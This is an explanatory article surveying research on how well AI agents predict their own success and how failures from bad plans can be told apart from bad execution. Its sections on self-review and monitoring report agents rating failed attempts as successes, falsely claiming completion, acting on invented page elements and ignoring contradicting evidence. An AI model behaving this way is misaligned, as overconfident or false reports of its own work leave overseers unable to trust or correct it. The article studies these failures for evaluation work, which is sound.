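Confidence rises during a software repair in one study and falls in the other. Several differences between the set-ups could explain this. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to read the record so far and prompted it to consider whether there were signs of confusion, which invites doubt. Kaddour and colleagues also looked only at unfinished runs, while Barkan and colleagues' later averages include completed repairs, with the last estimate carried forward. The models were also different, and the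 SWE-bench Pro repairs are larger. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. Neither study supports the idea that an agent's forecast becomes reliable simply because the agent is further along.

### Long searches

Research tasks raise a further problem because an agent may change its whole approach several times before it answers. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields. Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which all have downloadable weights, each made eight attempts at every question. In each attempt, the agent could search Google and read pages, with up to 80 tool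 calls.

Halfway through, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, while their success rate was 31%. By the end, their mean confidence had dropped to 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34.

The 46-point gap at the halfway mark compares two different events. The prompt asked how confident the agent was that its next action would return valuable information, not that it would answer the question. An agent could be right that 77% of its searches will turn up something useful and still solve only 31% of the questions. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show severe overconfidence, and it isn't comparable to the gaps in the tables above.

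The paper's result about ranking is better supported. The agents' stated confidence had an average AUROC of no more than 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and 0.85 at the end. An AUROC of 0.60 is little help in deciding which runs to stop. A supervisor who stopped every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the stopped runs would have been failures, compared with 62% of all runs.

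Li, Yu and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the two BrowseComp sets with two prompts that asked about reaching the correct final answer. Ranking was again weak early on and improved sharply near the end. But agents often change course, and even these prompts asked about the chance of success if the agent continued along its current path.

In one of the paper's examples, the question asked for a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. It lost confidence over the next few searches, switched to an approach based on the Nobel Prize, and then combined the two clues at 55%. This search led it to Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95% as it confirmed the answer. Its early estimates were for searches it later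 gave up, and its lowest estimate came immediately before it found Bartels.

Changes of direction like this were common. A program that looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last change, depending on how hard the questions were, and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. The pattern appeared among easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone can't explain it. But nobody watching a live run knows which change of direction will be the last. The later measurements also come from closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway, so the comparison fits the explanation but can't separate it from the effect of being later in the run.

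A second comparison supports the same conclusion. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a command line, GLM-4.7's confidence halfway through had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.59 on the research questions. Two Qwen3.5 models scored 0.66 and 0.78 on Terminal-Bench. Commands change files and settings, so abandoning an approach is harder than dropping a search, and the program detected a change of direction in only half of the Terminal-Bench runs.

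### When more information fails to help

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents reviewing a finished patch were, if anything, slightly worse at telling successes from failures than agents forecasting from only the task and the existing code, even though the reviewers had more information.

| Model | AUROC before the work | AUROC with the finished patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 |
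| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 |

No single difference is statistically significant. All three go the same way, but that would happen by chance one time in four even if they were independent, and they aren't, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks. The results weakly suggest that the early forecasts rank tasks better. They are stronger evidence that, surprisingly, seeing the patch brought no large improvement.

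The researchers suspect that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence and leads it to stop considering what makes the task hard. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser called qutebrowser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting but couldn't look it up. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. Reviewers told to look for bugs were still overconfident on average with all three models.

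*Blind Spots* reports an even starker case. Qwen3.5-9B had sensibly given itself an 18% chance of registering a machine-learning model. When it later read the logs of its 32 attempts, it scored 31 as successes, although only one had succeeded.

In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident whichever of them had written the patch, so favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the optimism. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

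Other results show that late information can help a great deal. The research agents' AUROC rose from 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at the end, and the three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 finished between 0.79 and 0.87. Several of the Sonnet models Barkan and colleagues tested also ranked their repairs significantly more accurately when reflecting on the submitted work than while doing it.

The kind of information an agent has may matter more than the amount. An agent at the end of a search has seen whether any page matched the clues, and an agent at a command line has seen what its commands returned. The patch reviewers could read the code but not run it, so they had little to judge by except whether the patch looked right. This would explain the difference, but the models, tasks and prompts also differed, and no study has given the same reviewer the same patches with and without test results.

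The record of a run can also contain warning signs that the agent's own confidence estimate doesn't reflect. Li, Yu and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's assessment predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence predicted it better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81.

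### Whether stronger models forecast better

GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), was much less overconfident than the two 9-billion-parameter models tested with it. Part of that difference arises automatically because a more capable model solves more tasks, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that forecasts improve with capability. For example, a model that always predicts an 80% chance of success is 40 points overconfident when it solves 40% of its tasks and 10 points overconfident when it solves 70%, even though it is no better at predicting its own success.

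The two small models in *Blind Spots* allow a rough comparison, because Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for command-line work. Tmax-9B had a smaller gap between predicted and actual success, mostly because it solved more tasks. On TBLite the gap was 16 points smaller, with about 13 points from solving more tasks and only 3 from lower forecasts. On the harder benchmark it was 17 points smaller, with about 10 from solving more tasks and 7 from lower forecasts.

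In Barkan and colleagues' short-task experiment, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but showed no trend in the Llama and GPT families. The Claude result needs caution, since overconfidence can fall when a model solves more tasks while repeating the same forecast. This is especially so because the researchers' capability score included performance on BigCodeBench itself. AUROC is a better test here because solving more tasks with the same forecast isn't enough to raise it. AUROC also appeared to improve with capability among the Claude models, but not in the other families, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

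On the long repairs, the set-ups that reasoned before answering were also no better than the others at predicting success, and some were worse. The researchers had expected reasoning to help, since training a model to reason might also teach it to notice when it is going wrong.

Among the research agents, the connection between solving more questions and predicting success better is similarly loose. Kimi K2.6, the largest and most successful of the five, had the best AUROC halfway through its runs, at 0.67. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved more questions than GLM-4.7 but had a lower AUROC, 0.56 against 0.59.

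Very small or old models can fail at a more basic level. Hathidara measured an ECE of 0.42 for an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent in the simulated household ALFWorld. On recorded runs from a simulated online shop, the same model gave a properly formatted confidence only 8% of the time. In all the recorded environments, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words predicted success better than its stated confidence did. But for the much larger models that Li, Yu and colleagues tested, stated confidence was usually the best single signal at the end of a run.

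GLM-5.2, the strongest recent model in these studies, solved 62% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the best systems solved 87%. Developers' own reports don't necessarily show how well those leading systems predict their success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but the card lists no test of predictions made before a task.

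The older gaps shouldn't be applied to the newest models. On the 642 tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, frontier models solve about 99%, and the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, failed only four. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of 99%, the worst in the table of early forecasts, would be almost exactly right for these systems on these tasks. A model that forecast 70% would be underconfident by about 29 points. Four failures are too few to test whether a model gives lower forecasts to the tasks it fails, so measuring that will take harder tasks.

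## Why a wrong prediction survives correct execution

An agent that expects to succeed and then fails may have misjudged its plan or executed a good plan badly. Better tools and more careful execution fix the second problem, but they don't change a misjudged plan, and the agent may not learn that it misjudged it.

### What the planner believes and what is true

Wang and colleagues define planning miscalibration by comparing two quantities:

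*J*(plan | information so far) and *E*(plan | full facts)

*J* is the planner's confidence that its chosen action will satisfy its current goal, given the question, the evidence it has gathered and the history of the attempt. *E* is whether the plan could in principle work given everything relevant, including facts the planner hasn't found. Planning miscalibration is a mismatch between *J* and *E*.

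This definition is too broad if read literally. Given all the facts, a plan either can reach its goal or can't, so a planner that is honestly unsure will never match *E* exactly. The definition makes more sense when applied to many plans, so that about nine in ten of the plans a planner rates at 90% should be feasible. Wang and colleagues probably mean something like this, because they also mention "unwarranted confidence", but they never turn *J* into a probability.

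The Theranos case, from a hand-written set of multi-step questions called Bamboogle, is an example of a mismatch. No authoritative list of the whistleblowers existed, so *E* was zero for the planner's search and for every rewording of the query.

The system recovered when its diagnoser, a copy of the same model acting as critic, warned the planner not to assume that it can get all the information when a task depends on authoritative or inaccessible sources. The diagnoser told the planner to change the goal in such cases to something it can verify. The planner narrowed its goal and answered the question. The executor and tools were the same as before, so the task had been feasible all along and only the original plan was infeasible.

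### Plan times execution

The argument that good execution can't rescue a bad forecast starts from a simple premise. A plan reaches its goal only if the plan is sufficient and the executor follows it. The chance of reaching the goal is then

P(goal reached) = P(plan suffices) × P(correct execution | plan suffices)

Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to its plan being sufficient, but only 40% of the plans it rates this way are. Suppose also that the executor carries out 80% of plans correctly, and the planner has this figure.

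| Execution | Planner's forecast | True chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 80% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Always correct | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Perfect execution raises the true chance of success by 8 percentage points and the forecast by 18, so the agent succeeds more often but is also more overconfident. The gap between the forecast and the true chance equals the planner's error about the plan (0.5) multiplied by the execution rate, so it is largest when execution is perfect.

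The premise has exceptions. A badly worded query can still return the right page, and a model can guess an answer from memory after its search fails. A bigger problem is that agents usually get to try more than one plan per attempt. If an agent with perfect execution can try three plans in turn, each with an independent 40% chance, and can tell when one has failed, it succeeds 78% of the time. If it forecasts 90% for each plan, its overall forecast is 99.9%, so the gap between forecast and actual success shrinks from 50 points to about 22. But if all three plans rest on the same false assumption, as in the Theranos searches, they fail together and the true chance stays at 40%.

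The multiplication is valid only if the 0.8 is the execution rate for plans that suffice, which may differ from the executor's overall rate. Under Lin and colleagues' formula for dependent steps, a 40% chance of a sufficient plan and an 80% overall chance of correct execution are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 20% to 40%. The direction of the dependence isn't obvious. Hard tasks probably produce both worse plans and more execution errors, but some insufficient plans are very easy to execute correctly, such as searching for something that doesn't exist. If execution is perfect, the true chance of success is 40% regardless of the dependence.

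The claim that the gap *grows* is the weakest part, since it assumes that the planner accounts for the better executor. If someone upgrades the executor and the planner keeps forecasting 72%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. Errors can also cancel. A planner that greatly overestimates its plans and greatly underestimates its executor might forecast accurately for a while, until it updates its estimate of the executor. The weaker claim that correct execution does not by itself change the planner's 0.9 holds in all of these cases. Only evidence can change that number, so execution helps only if it produces evidence and the planner updates on it.

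### Why a working tool raises no alarm

Wang and colleagues call planning miscalibration *latent* because an infeasible plan can be coherent and run without errors. For example, a search for a list that doesn't exist still returns web pages about the subject, so a monitor that checks for failed tool calls finds none.

Even asking agents to rate the plan beforehand may not expose the problem. Wang and colleagues have their agents rate feasibility from 1 to 5, but the rating instructions are mostly about how well the plan is worked out. A 5 requires fully specified tools and parameters and tight reasoning from the available information. A 1, labelled "Weak Feasibility", is for plans that are vague or use the wrong tool. The scale has no score for a clear, well-argued plan that can't work, so a precise search for the Theranos list could score highly unless the rater questioned whether the list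 existed.

Some tools give a model more warning than others that its answer may be wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a search engine with a code interpreter, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered questions unaided, then with a tool and instructions for using it, and then after reinforcement learning, which trained it by rewarding good use of the tool. The researchers averaged the model's confidence in its wrong answers on the questions that all three versions got wrong, so a lower average is better.

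| Questions | Tool | Unaided | Tool, by instruction | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (general knowledge) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, whereas code made it less confident in them. Search was still useful, since it raised accuracy on NQ from 15.5% to 43.1%.

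Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A code interpreter reports syntax errors and crashes, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. They suggest that the model treats searching as a sufficient check, and mistakes shared words between a passage and the question for support. This explanation would fit the Theranos searches, but they inferred it from the pattern of results and didn't test it directly.

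The comparison has other weaknesses. The model used search for factual questions and code for mathematics, so the subject could account for part of the difference. Its confidence in its wrong mathematics answers also started at 97%, which left little room for it to rise. Code also doesn't solve the problem. A program can run without an error and still compute the wrong thing, and the trained model was still at least 87% confident in its wrong answers.

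### How new information buries the mistake

Wang and colleagues also call planning miscalibration *dynamic*, because *J* changes every time the planner learns something, while *E* stays fixed as long as the facts and tools do. *J* should change, since the planner gathers information in order to update it. The danger is that the planner judges each new plan without ever revisiting the judgment that was wrong.

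Suppose a search for a full list of whistleblowers turns up a page about one of them. The planner uses that name in a new query and now has a better reason to think the search will work, so the new plan looks like progress. But the planner still believes a complete list exists, and because it never recorded its confidence in the earlier plan, it has no failed prediction to learn from.

Wang and colleagues describe this process but do not measure it. Barkan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from their coding contracts, where models saw the results of their own earlier attempts. Half of those attempts had failed, yet every model kept predicting an average success rate above 50%. With experience, many of the larger models became much less willing to accept contracts, although their stated predictions fell comparatively little.

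An agent can also keep a wrong belief when the errors are visible. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a directory for a file while running a simulation of atoms. It blamed the resulting problems on the heating rate and went through three errors without revising any of its six hypotheses.

### Picking the best-looking plan

A planner that compares several plans and picks the one it rates highest tends to overrate its choice, even if its ratings are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the choosing itself causes this, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate happened to be too high.

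Suppose a planner generates nine candidate plans, as Wang and colleagues' planner does each round, and each plan has a true 50% chance of working. Suppose also that the planner's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of nine such errors averages about 1.485 standard deviations above zero, so the plan with the highest estimate appears to have about a 65% chance of working. It still works half the time, even when the agent executes it perfectly.

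The effect is smaller when some plans really are better than others. With three options and errors of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 if they are two apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the last two figures from 0.22 and 0.05 after finding a mistake in their simulation, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

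Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates independent errors from shared ones. Applied to plans, it becomes

overstatement = *κe*² / √(*s*² + *e*²) + *b*

Here *e* is the standard deviation of the independent errors, *s* is the standard deviation of the plans' true chances, and *b* is the average error common to all the plans. The factor *κ* depends on the number of plans and is about 1.485 for nine. If *e* and *s* are both 10 points and *b* is zero, the winning plan has an estimated 71% chance of success but a true chance of about 60%. Picking it was still right, because 60% is better than the 50% average, but the estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, which in this example means halving its distance from 50%.

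If all nine plans share the mistaken assumption that the Theranos list exists, choosing among them neither worsens nor removes the error, so the optimizer's curse is a poor explanation of the Theranos case. The curse matters more for a planner whose ratings are noisy, but neither paper measured how much of the error in a planner's own ratings is noise.

Hu and Tang measured the curse in a related setting. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best-scoring version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the gains from changes accepted in the first round were overstated by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 their model predicted. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 0.1 points. Those ratings came from test results, whereas a planner rating an untried plan has no comparable evidence to make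 its estimate more reliable.

### When evidence corrects the next plan

There is a good objection to all this. Correct execution produces evidence, and evidence should correct the next plan. In principle, good execution even makes failure more informative. If the planner believes that its plan suffices with probability *j*, and execution is correct with probability *x*, then after the plan fails to reach its goal the belief should fall to

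*j*(1 − *x*) / (1 − *jx*)

With *j* at 0.9 and *x* at 0.8, one failure should lower belief in the plan to 0.64. With perfect execution, it should fall to zero, because only a flaw in the plan could explain the failure.

A failure refutes only the plan that failed. A search that finds no list of whistleblowers shows that the query didn't work, but the planner can still believe that the list exists and that a better query would find it. How much that belief should fall depends on how likely each search was to find the list if it existed. Starting from 90%, four independent failed searches should lower the belief to 36% if each had a 50% chance of finding the list, but only to 86% if each had a 10% chance. An agent that attributes every failure to poor keywords is in effect assuming that each search had a low chance of success, so it can keep searching for a long time without being inconsistent.

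Agents correct many of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent looking up a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

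That kind of error is visible on the screen, and the agent knows what the screen should have looked like. An infeasible plan often produces no visible mismatch. Duan and colleagues also counted an agent as recovered once it had fixed the local error, whether or not it finished the task, so an agent that corrected its typing but continued with an infeasible plan would still count as recovered.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report worse results in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty belief or other state that caused it.

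The researchers examined only failed runs, so the 88% isn't a general rate of ignoring evidence. Agents may often notice the contradiction and go on to succeed, but those runs couldn't appear in the sample. The study is more useful for showing why failing runs stay wrong. Usually the record contained evidence that contradicted the error in time. In the other 28% of cases it didn't, and even an attentive agent would have had to go looking for evidence.

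Agents can overlook evidence they have already found. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, one agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports on tasks where researchers had planted a solution for agents to find. In the software repair tasks, among attempts where an agent came across the solution but didn't use it, over 96% contained no mention of it afterward, so the agents had overlooked the solution rather than rejected it as a trap.

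An agent is most likely to correct its next plan from evidence when a bad plan produces a visibly different result from a good one and the agent checks for that difference. Even then, it has to question the assumption behind the plan as well as the action. The Theranos planner questioned both only after the diagnoser's warning.

### Overconfident or just unskilled

Perhaps "planning miscalibration" is only a grand name for bad planning. A weak planner will produce infeasible plans whatever it believes about them.

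A planner can be unskilled but perfectly calibrated. This is true of a planner whose plans would work 40% of the time if executed correctly, and which assigns each plan a 40% chance of working. If it assigns each a 90% chance, it is both unskilled and miscalibrated. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of the probabilities assigned before execution and a check on whether the plans could have worked. That check requires separating failures caused by bad plans from failures caused by bad execution.

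An agent's choice of plan doesn't show whether it believes the plan will work. Wang and colleagues treat a planner as implicitly affirming that its plan is feasible, but an agent with no better idea may choose a plan it considers unlikely to succeed. Nobody asked the Theranos planner for a probability, so we can't tell whether it kept searching because it was sure the list existed or because it couldn't think of anything else to do.

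One way to test whether miscalibration lowers a planner's success rate is to give it an alternative plan. Suppose the planner rates its favorite plan at 90% when the truth is 40%, and correctly rates a fallback at 50%. It will choose the favorite, and its chance of success will be 10 percentage points lower than with the fallback. If the fallback had only a 30% chance, the favorite would be the right choice, and correcting its rating wouldn't improve the chance of success, though a better planner might. The correction could still help the agent decide whether to attempt the task or ask for help.

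This makes it hard to say how many failures planning miscalibration causes. Wang and colleagues write that such failures arise often, but they don't report what share of all failures these make up. Annotations by Wang, Wen and colleagues give a rough idea of where failures begin. Of the 95 runs, 24 first went wrong while an agent was choosing or revising a plan, an action or a delegation, and 34 while it was carrying something out. The 24 can't be used to estimate the share caused by miscalibration, because they include poor choices of every kind and the annotators didn't record how confident the agents had been.

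## How to tell a bad plan from bad execution

An agent plans to book a direct flight between two cities, enters the wrong date and fails. The right date would have saved the booking if an airline flies that route directly. If none does, the plan would have failed on any date, but the log can look the same in both cases.

Evaluators therefore need to ask separately whether the plan could reach its goal and whether the agent carried it out correctly. The two answers give four possible cases.

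| | Execution correct | Execution faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan can reach its goal | The actions match the plan, the tools return valid results and the agent reaches the goal. | The log shows a wrong date, an invalid command or a skipped step. Correcting it lets the plan succeed. |
| Plan can't reach its goal | The log shows no errors and no progress. Each search returns pages, but never the fact the agent needs. | The log shows an error, but correcting it only produces a clean failure. |

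The Theranos searches belong in the bottom-left cell. The bottom-right cell is the easiest to misread, because people blame the visible error. An attempt that starts in the top-left cell can still fail, since the agent may make a bad plan later or a faulty test may reject good work.

The two rows differ in what would have happened without the mistakes, and a log records only what did happen. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as an independent grade for the plan, a second run without the mistakes, or a task already known to be impossible.

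### Grade the plan on paper

The easiest check is to grade the plan without running it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way, using 4,209 cases from 22 fields. In the main test, a model received a request and a list of tools, and had to write the whole plan at once, including every tool call, its arguments and the reason for it. Another model, given a reference solution, then judged the plan. It marked the plan correct only if it was logically sound, executable and complete. It also graded the plan from 0 to 1 and noted any of six kinds of error.

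| Error | What it means | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Misreads what the user wants | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Incompleteness | Leaves out part of the task | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Constraint | Breaks an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4% | 43.7% |
| Logic | Puts steps in an impossible order or skips a prerequisite | 6.3% | 36.4% |
| Tool use | Misunderstands what a tool does | 2.3% | 15.2% |
| Hallucination | Relies on an invented fact or result | 3.8% | 9.3% |

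The percentages are shares of plans, and one plan can contain several errors. GPT-5 wrote correct plans for 74.5% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 64.1%, GPT-4o for 19.5% and the weakest model for 8.4%. GPT-4o's average grade was still 0.62, so many of its incorrect plans were partly right.

A plan's grade holds only for the set of tools the planner had. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77% to 55% on a matched set of tasks.

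Plans with better grades also led to better results, but the results improved much less than the grades. The researchers had three models write plans for 400 tasks in two simulated environments. Gemini 3 Pro criticized each plan using the error categories, the model that wrote the plan revised it, and the same executor ran both versions. Performance improved for all three models in both environments. In one environment, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that counted as correct rose from 43% to 83.5%, while its average task reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69.

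This may be because the executor failed on many of the improved plans, or because it had already been working around the flaws in the old ones. The revisions may also have suited the grading criteria better than they suited the task, since the critic and the final grade used the same criteria. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found an even weaker connection. They had a model rate plans for tasks in the simulated household ALFWorld on a scale from 0 to 3, then compared the ratings with the outcomes. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.18, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Most average ratings were above 2.5, which left little room to separate good plans from bad ones.

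Grading a plan without executing it is good at catching a missing step or a broken instruction. It can catch a false assumption about the world only if the grader knows something the planner didn't. Sun and colleagues gave their judge a reference solution to help with this, but someone auditing an agent on new tasks usually has none.

### Start from a good plan

Another approach is to measure how often plans that experts consider good still fail. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, do both or do neither. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details.

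Of 717 attempts with a top-rated plan, 235 (about a third) produced a wrong result, so an investigator can't assume that a good plan was carried out correctly. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but gave at least one of them a wrong parameter, such as a date or an amount. In 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. In the remaining 2.6%, it chose the wrong action.

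That fraction shouldn't be applied to current agents, because the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and one task caused most of the failures. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, the published success rates imply about 125 failures with top-rated plans, about 108 of them in planning a trip to Japan. The agent working alone succeeded at the trip task 6% of the time, compared with 98% for the flight booking, although both plans had the top rating.

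The trip also shows that the line between planning and execution can be blurred. One step was to select a suggested itinerary, and the agent often picked one that didn't match the request. He et al. count this as an execution error because the plan was correct. But if the plan had stated which itinerary to choose, the same mistake would have been a planning error. The less detail a plan contains, the more decisions it leaves to the executor, and the more failures will look like bad execution. Auditors therefore have to define in advance which decisions belong to the plan.

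Whether a plan is good enough can also depend on who or what carries it out. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could perform only one action per step. Without intervention, the agent missed a transaction and failed every time. A person following the same plan would probably have made both transactions.

People were poor at spotting this. In the group that could change neither the plan nor the actions, 89% said they trusted the currency plan to produce a correct outcome, so a plan seeming sensible to readers is weak evidence that it will work.

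### Check whether the agent followed the plan

A failed run is weak evidence against a plan that the agent abandoned. Oota and colleagues had three models write plans and gave each plan to a general-purpose executor, which could read the plan but could choose any next action. A program then checked whether the planned steps appeared in the log in the right order, allowing for extra actions between them.

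Agents often departed from their plans. On household tasks, software repairs and one set of web tasks, they kept to the planned order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On WebArena, another set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

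These figures are rough, because even people disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan. Two annotators read 100 household runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other, so its label for a single run is weak evidence of whether the agent followed its plan.

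Departing from a plan isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that finds the object it needs in the first drawer should skip the planned search of the second. If the agent then fails the task, skipping that search may not have caused the failure.

Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce different kinds of plan. DeepSeek-V4 solved 48% of the household tasks with the general-purpose executor and 92% with the best of the new ones. The best executor had more chances to succeed, because it carried out several candidate plans and kept the most promising result. With an executor that followed one fixed plan without revising it, the model solved 56%. Each executor also worked from its own plans, so neither comparison shows how much poor execution had been hurting good plans.

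One result comes closer to isolating bad plans. When an executor revised its plan after each step, it completed every planned step in the household tasks, yet DeepSeek-V4 still failed 37% of those tasks. These failures are good candidates for the bottom-left cell of the table, but completing a step doesn't prove that it was done correctly, and a plan that keeps changing is easier to complete.

### Trace a loop to its source

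When an agent is stuck in a loop, the way it repeats itself may show which part is at fault. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in CHIEF, a method for finding the source of a failure in a system of cooperating agents.

CHIEF uses a language model to divide the log into subtasks and record what each agent observed, thought, did and got back. For each subtask, it writes a description of what success would have looked like. It then works backward from the failure, looking for the first point where the record departs from those descriptions, and ignores errors that the agents later corrected.

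When an agent gets stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if it keeps issuing essentially the same instruction despite repeated error signals. CHIEF attributes the failure to the executor if the planner tries valid alternatives, such as a different tool or different arguments, and the executor keeps returning abnormal results.

The rule suits loops with visible errors, but the Theranos searches may have given the planner no error signal to ignore. CHIEF would also have to classify each reworded query as either a repeat of the same instruction or a real change of strategy. If it classified each rewording as a valid change, it could attribute the failure to the executor, even though the list the executor was told to find didn't exist.

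Wang, Wu and colleagues tested CHIEF on 184 failed runs in which human experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these, 58 came from a hand-built system and 126 from systems designed by an algorithm. The table shows how often CHIEF agreed with the experts when it didn't have the correct answer to the task.

| Failed runs | Right agent | Right step | Right agent by guessing | Right step by guessing |
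|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 72% | 29% | 12% | 4% |
| Algorithm-designed systems | 69% | 46% | 29% | 19% |

CHIEF is therefore useful for sorting many failures, but someone still has to read the log to find the exact mistake. Attributing a failure to the planner also doesn't prove that its plan was infeasible, since a planner can fail by passing on an unclear instruction.

The method's definition of a root cause is also a problem. It looks for the earliest single action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose the flight agent has entered the wrong date for a route that doesn't exist, and would get the date wrong on any route. Correcting only one of these errors wouldn't save the booking, so by this definition the failure has no root cause, even though both the plan and the execution were bad. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't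 tested CHIEF on failures that build up from several smaller errors.

### Set a task that can't be done

Impossible tasks rule out poor execution as the cause of failure, because even perfect execution can't complete them. If an agent is asked to make a payment and none of its tools can make one, it should say that the task can't be done. An agent that carries on has either misjudged the task or judged it correctly and continued anyway.

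*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran an early version of this test. It froze agents' work at moments when the goal was unreachable and the evidence for this was already in view, such as a request to fill in a field that the page didn't have. It then asked models for the next action. The models acted on something invented, such as a button that wasn't there, in 35% to 65% of these cases. A language model scored the responses, and its verdicts matched human ones only about three quarters of the time across the benchmark. The test covered a single action, so it couldn't show whether an agent would have noticed the problem a few steps later.

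Whether an agent refuses an impossible task depends on why the task is impossible. Sun and colleagues made 100 of their planning tasks unsolvable in four ways and counted how often each model refused. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of the contradictory tasks and 16% of those that lacked a necessary tool. A planner can find a contradiction by reading the request, but it has to work out what the task requires before it can notice that a tool is missing.

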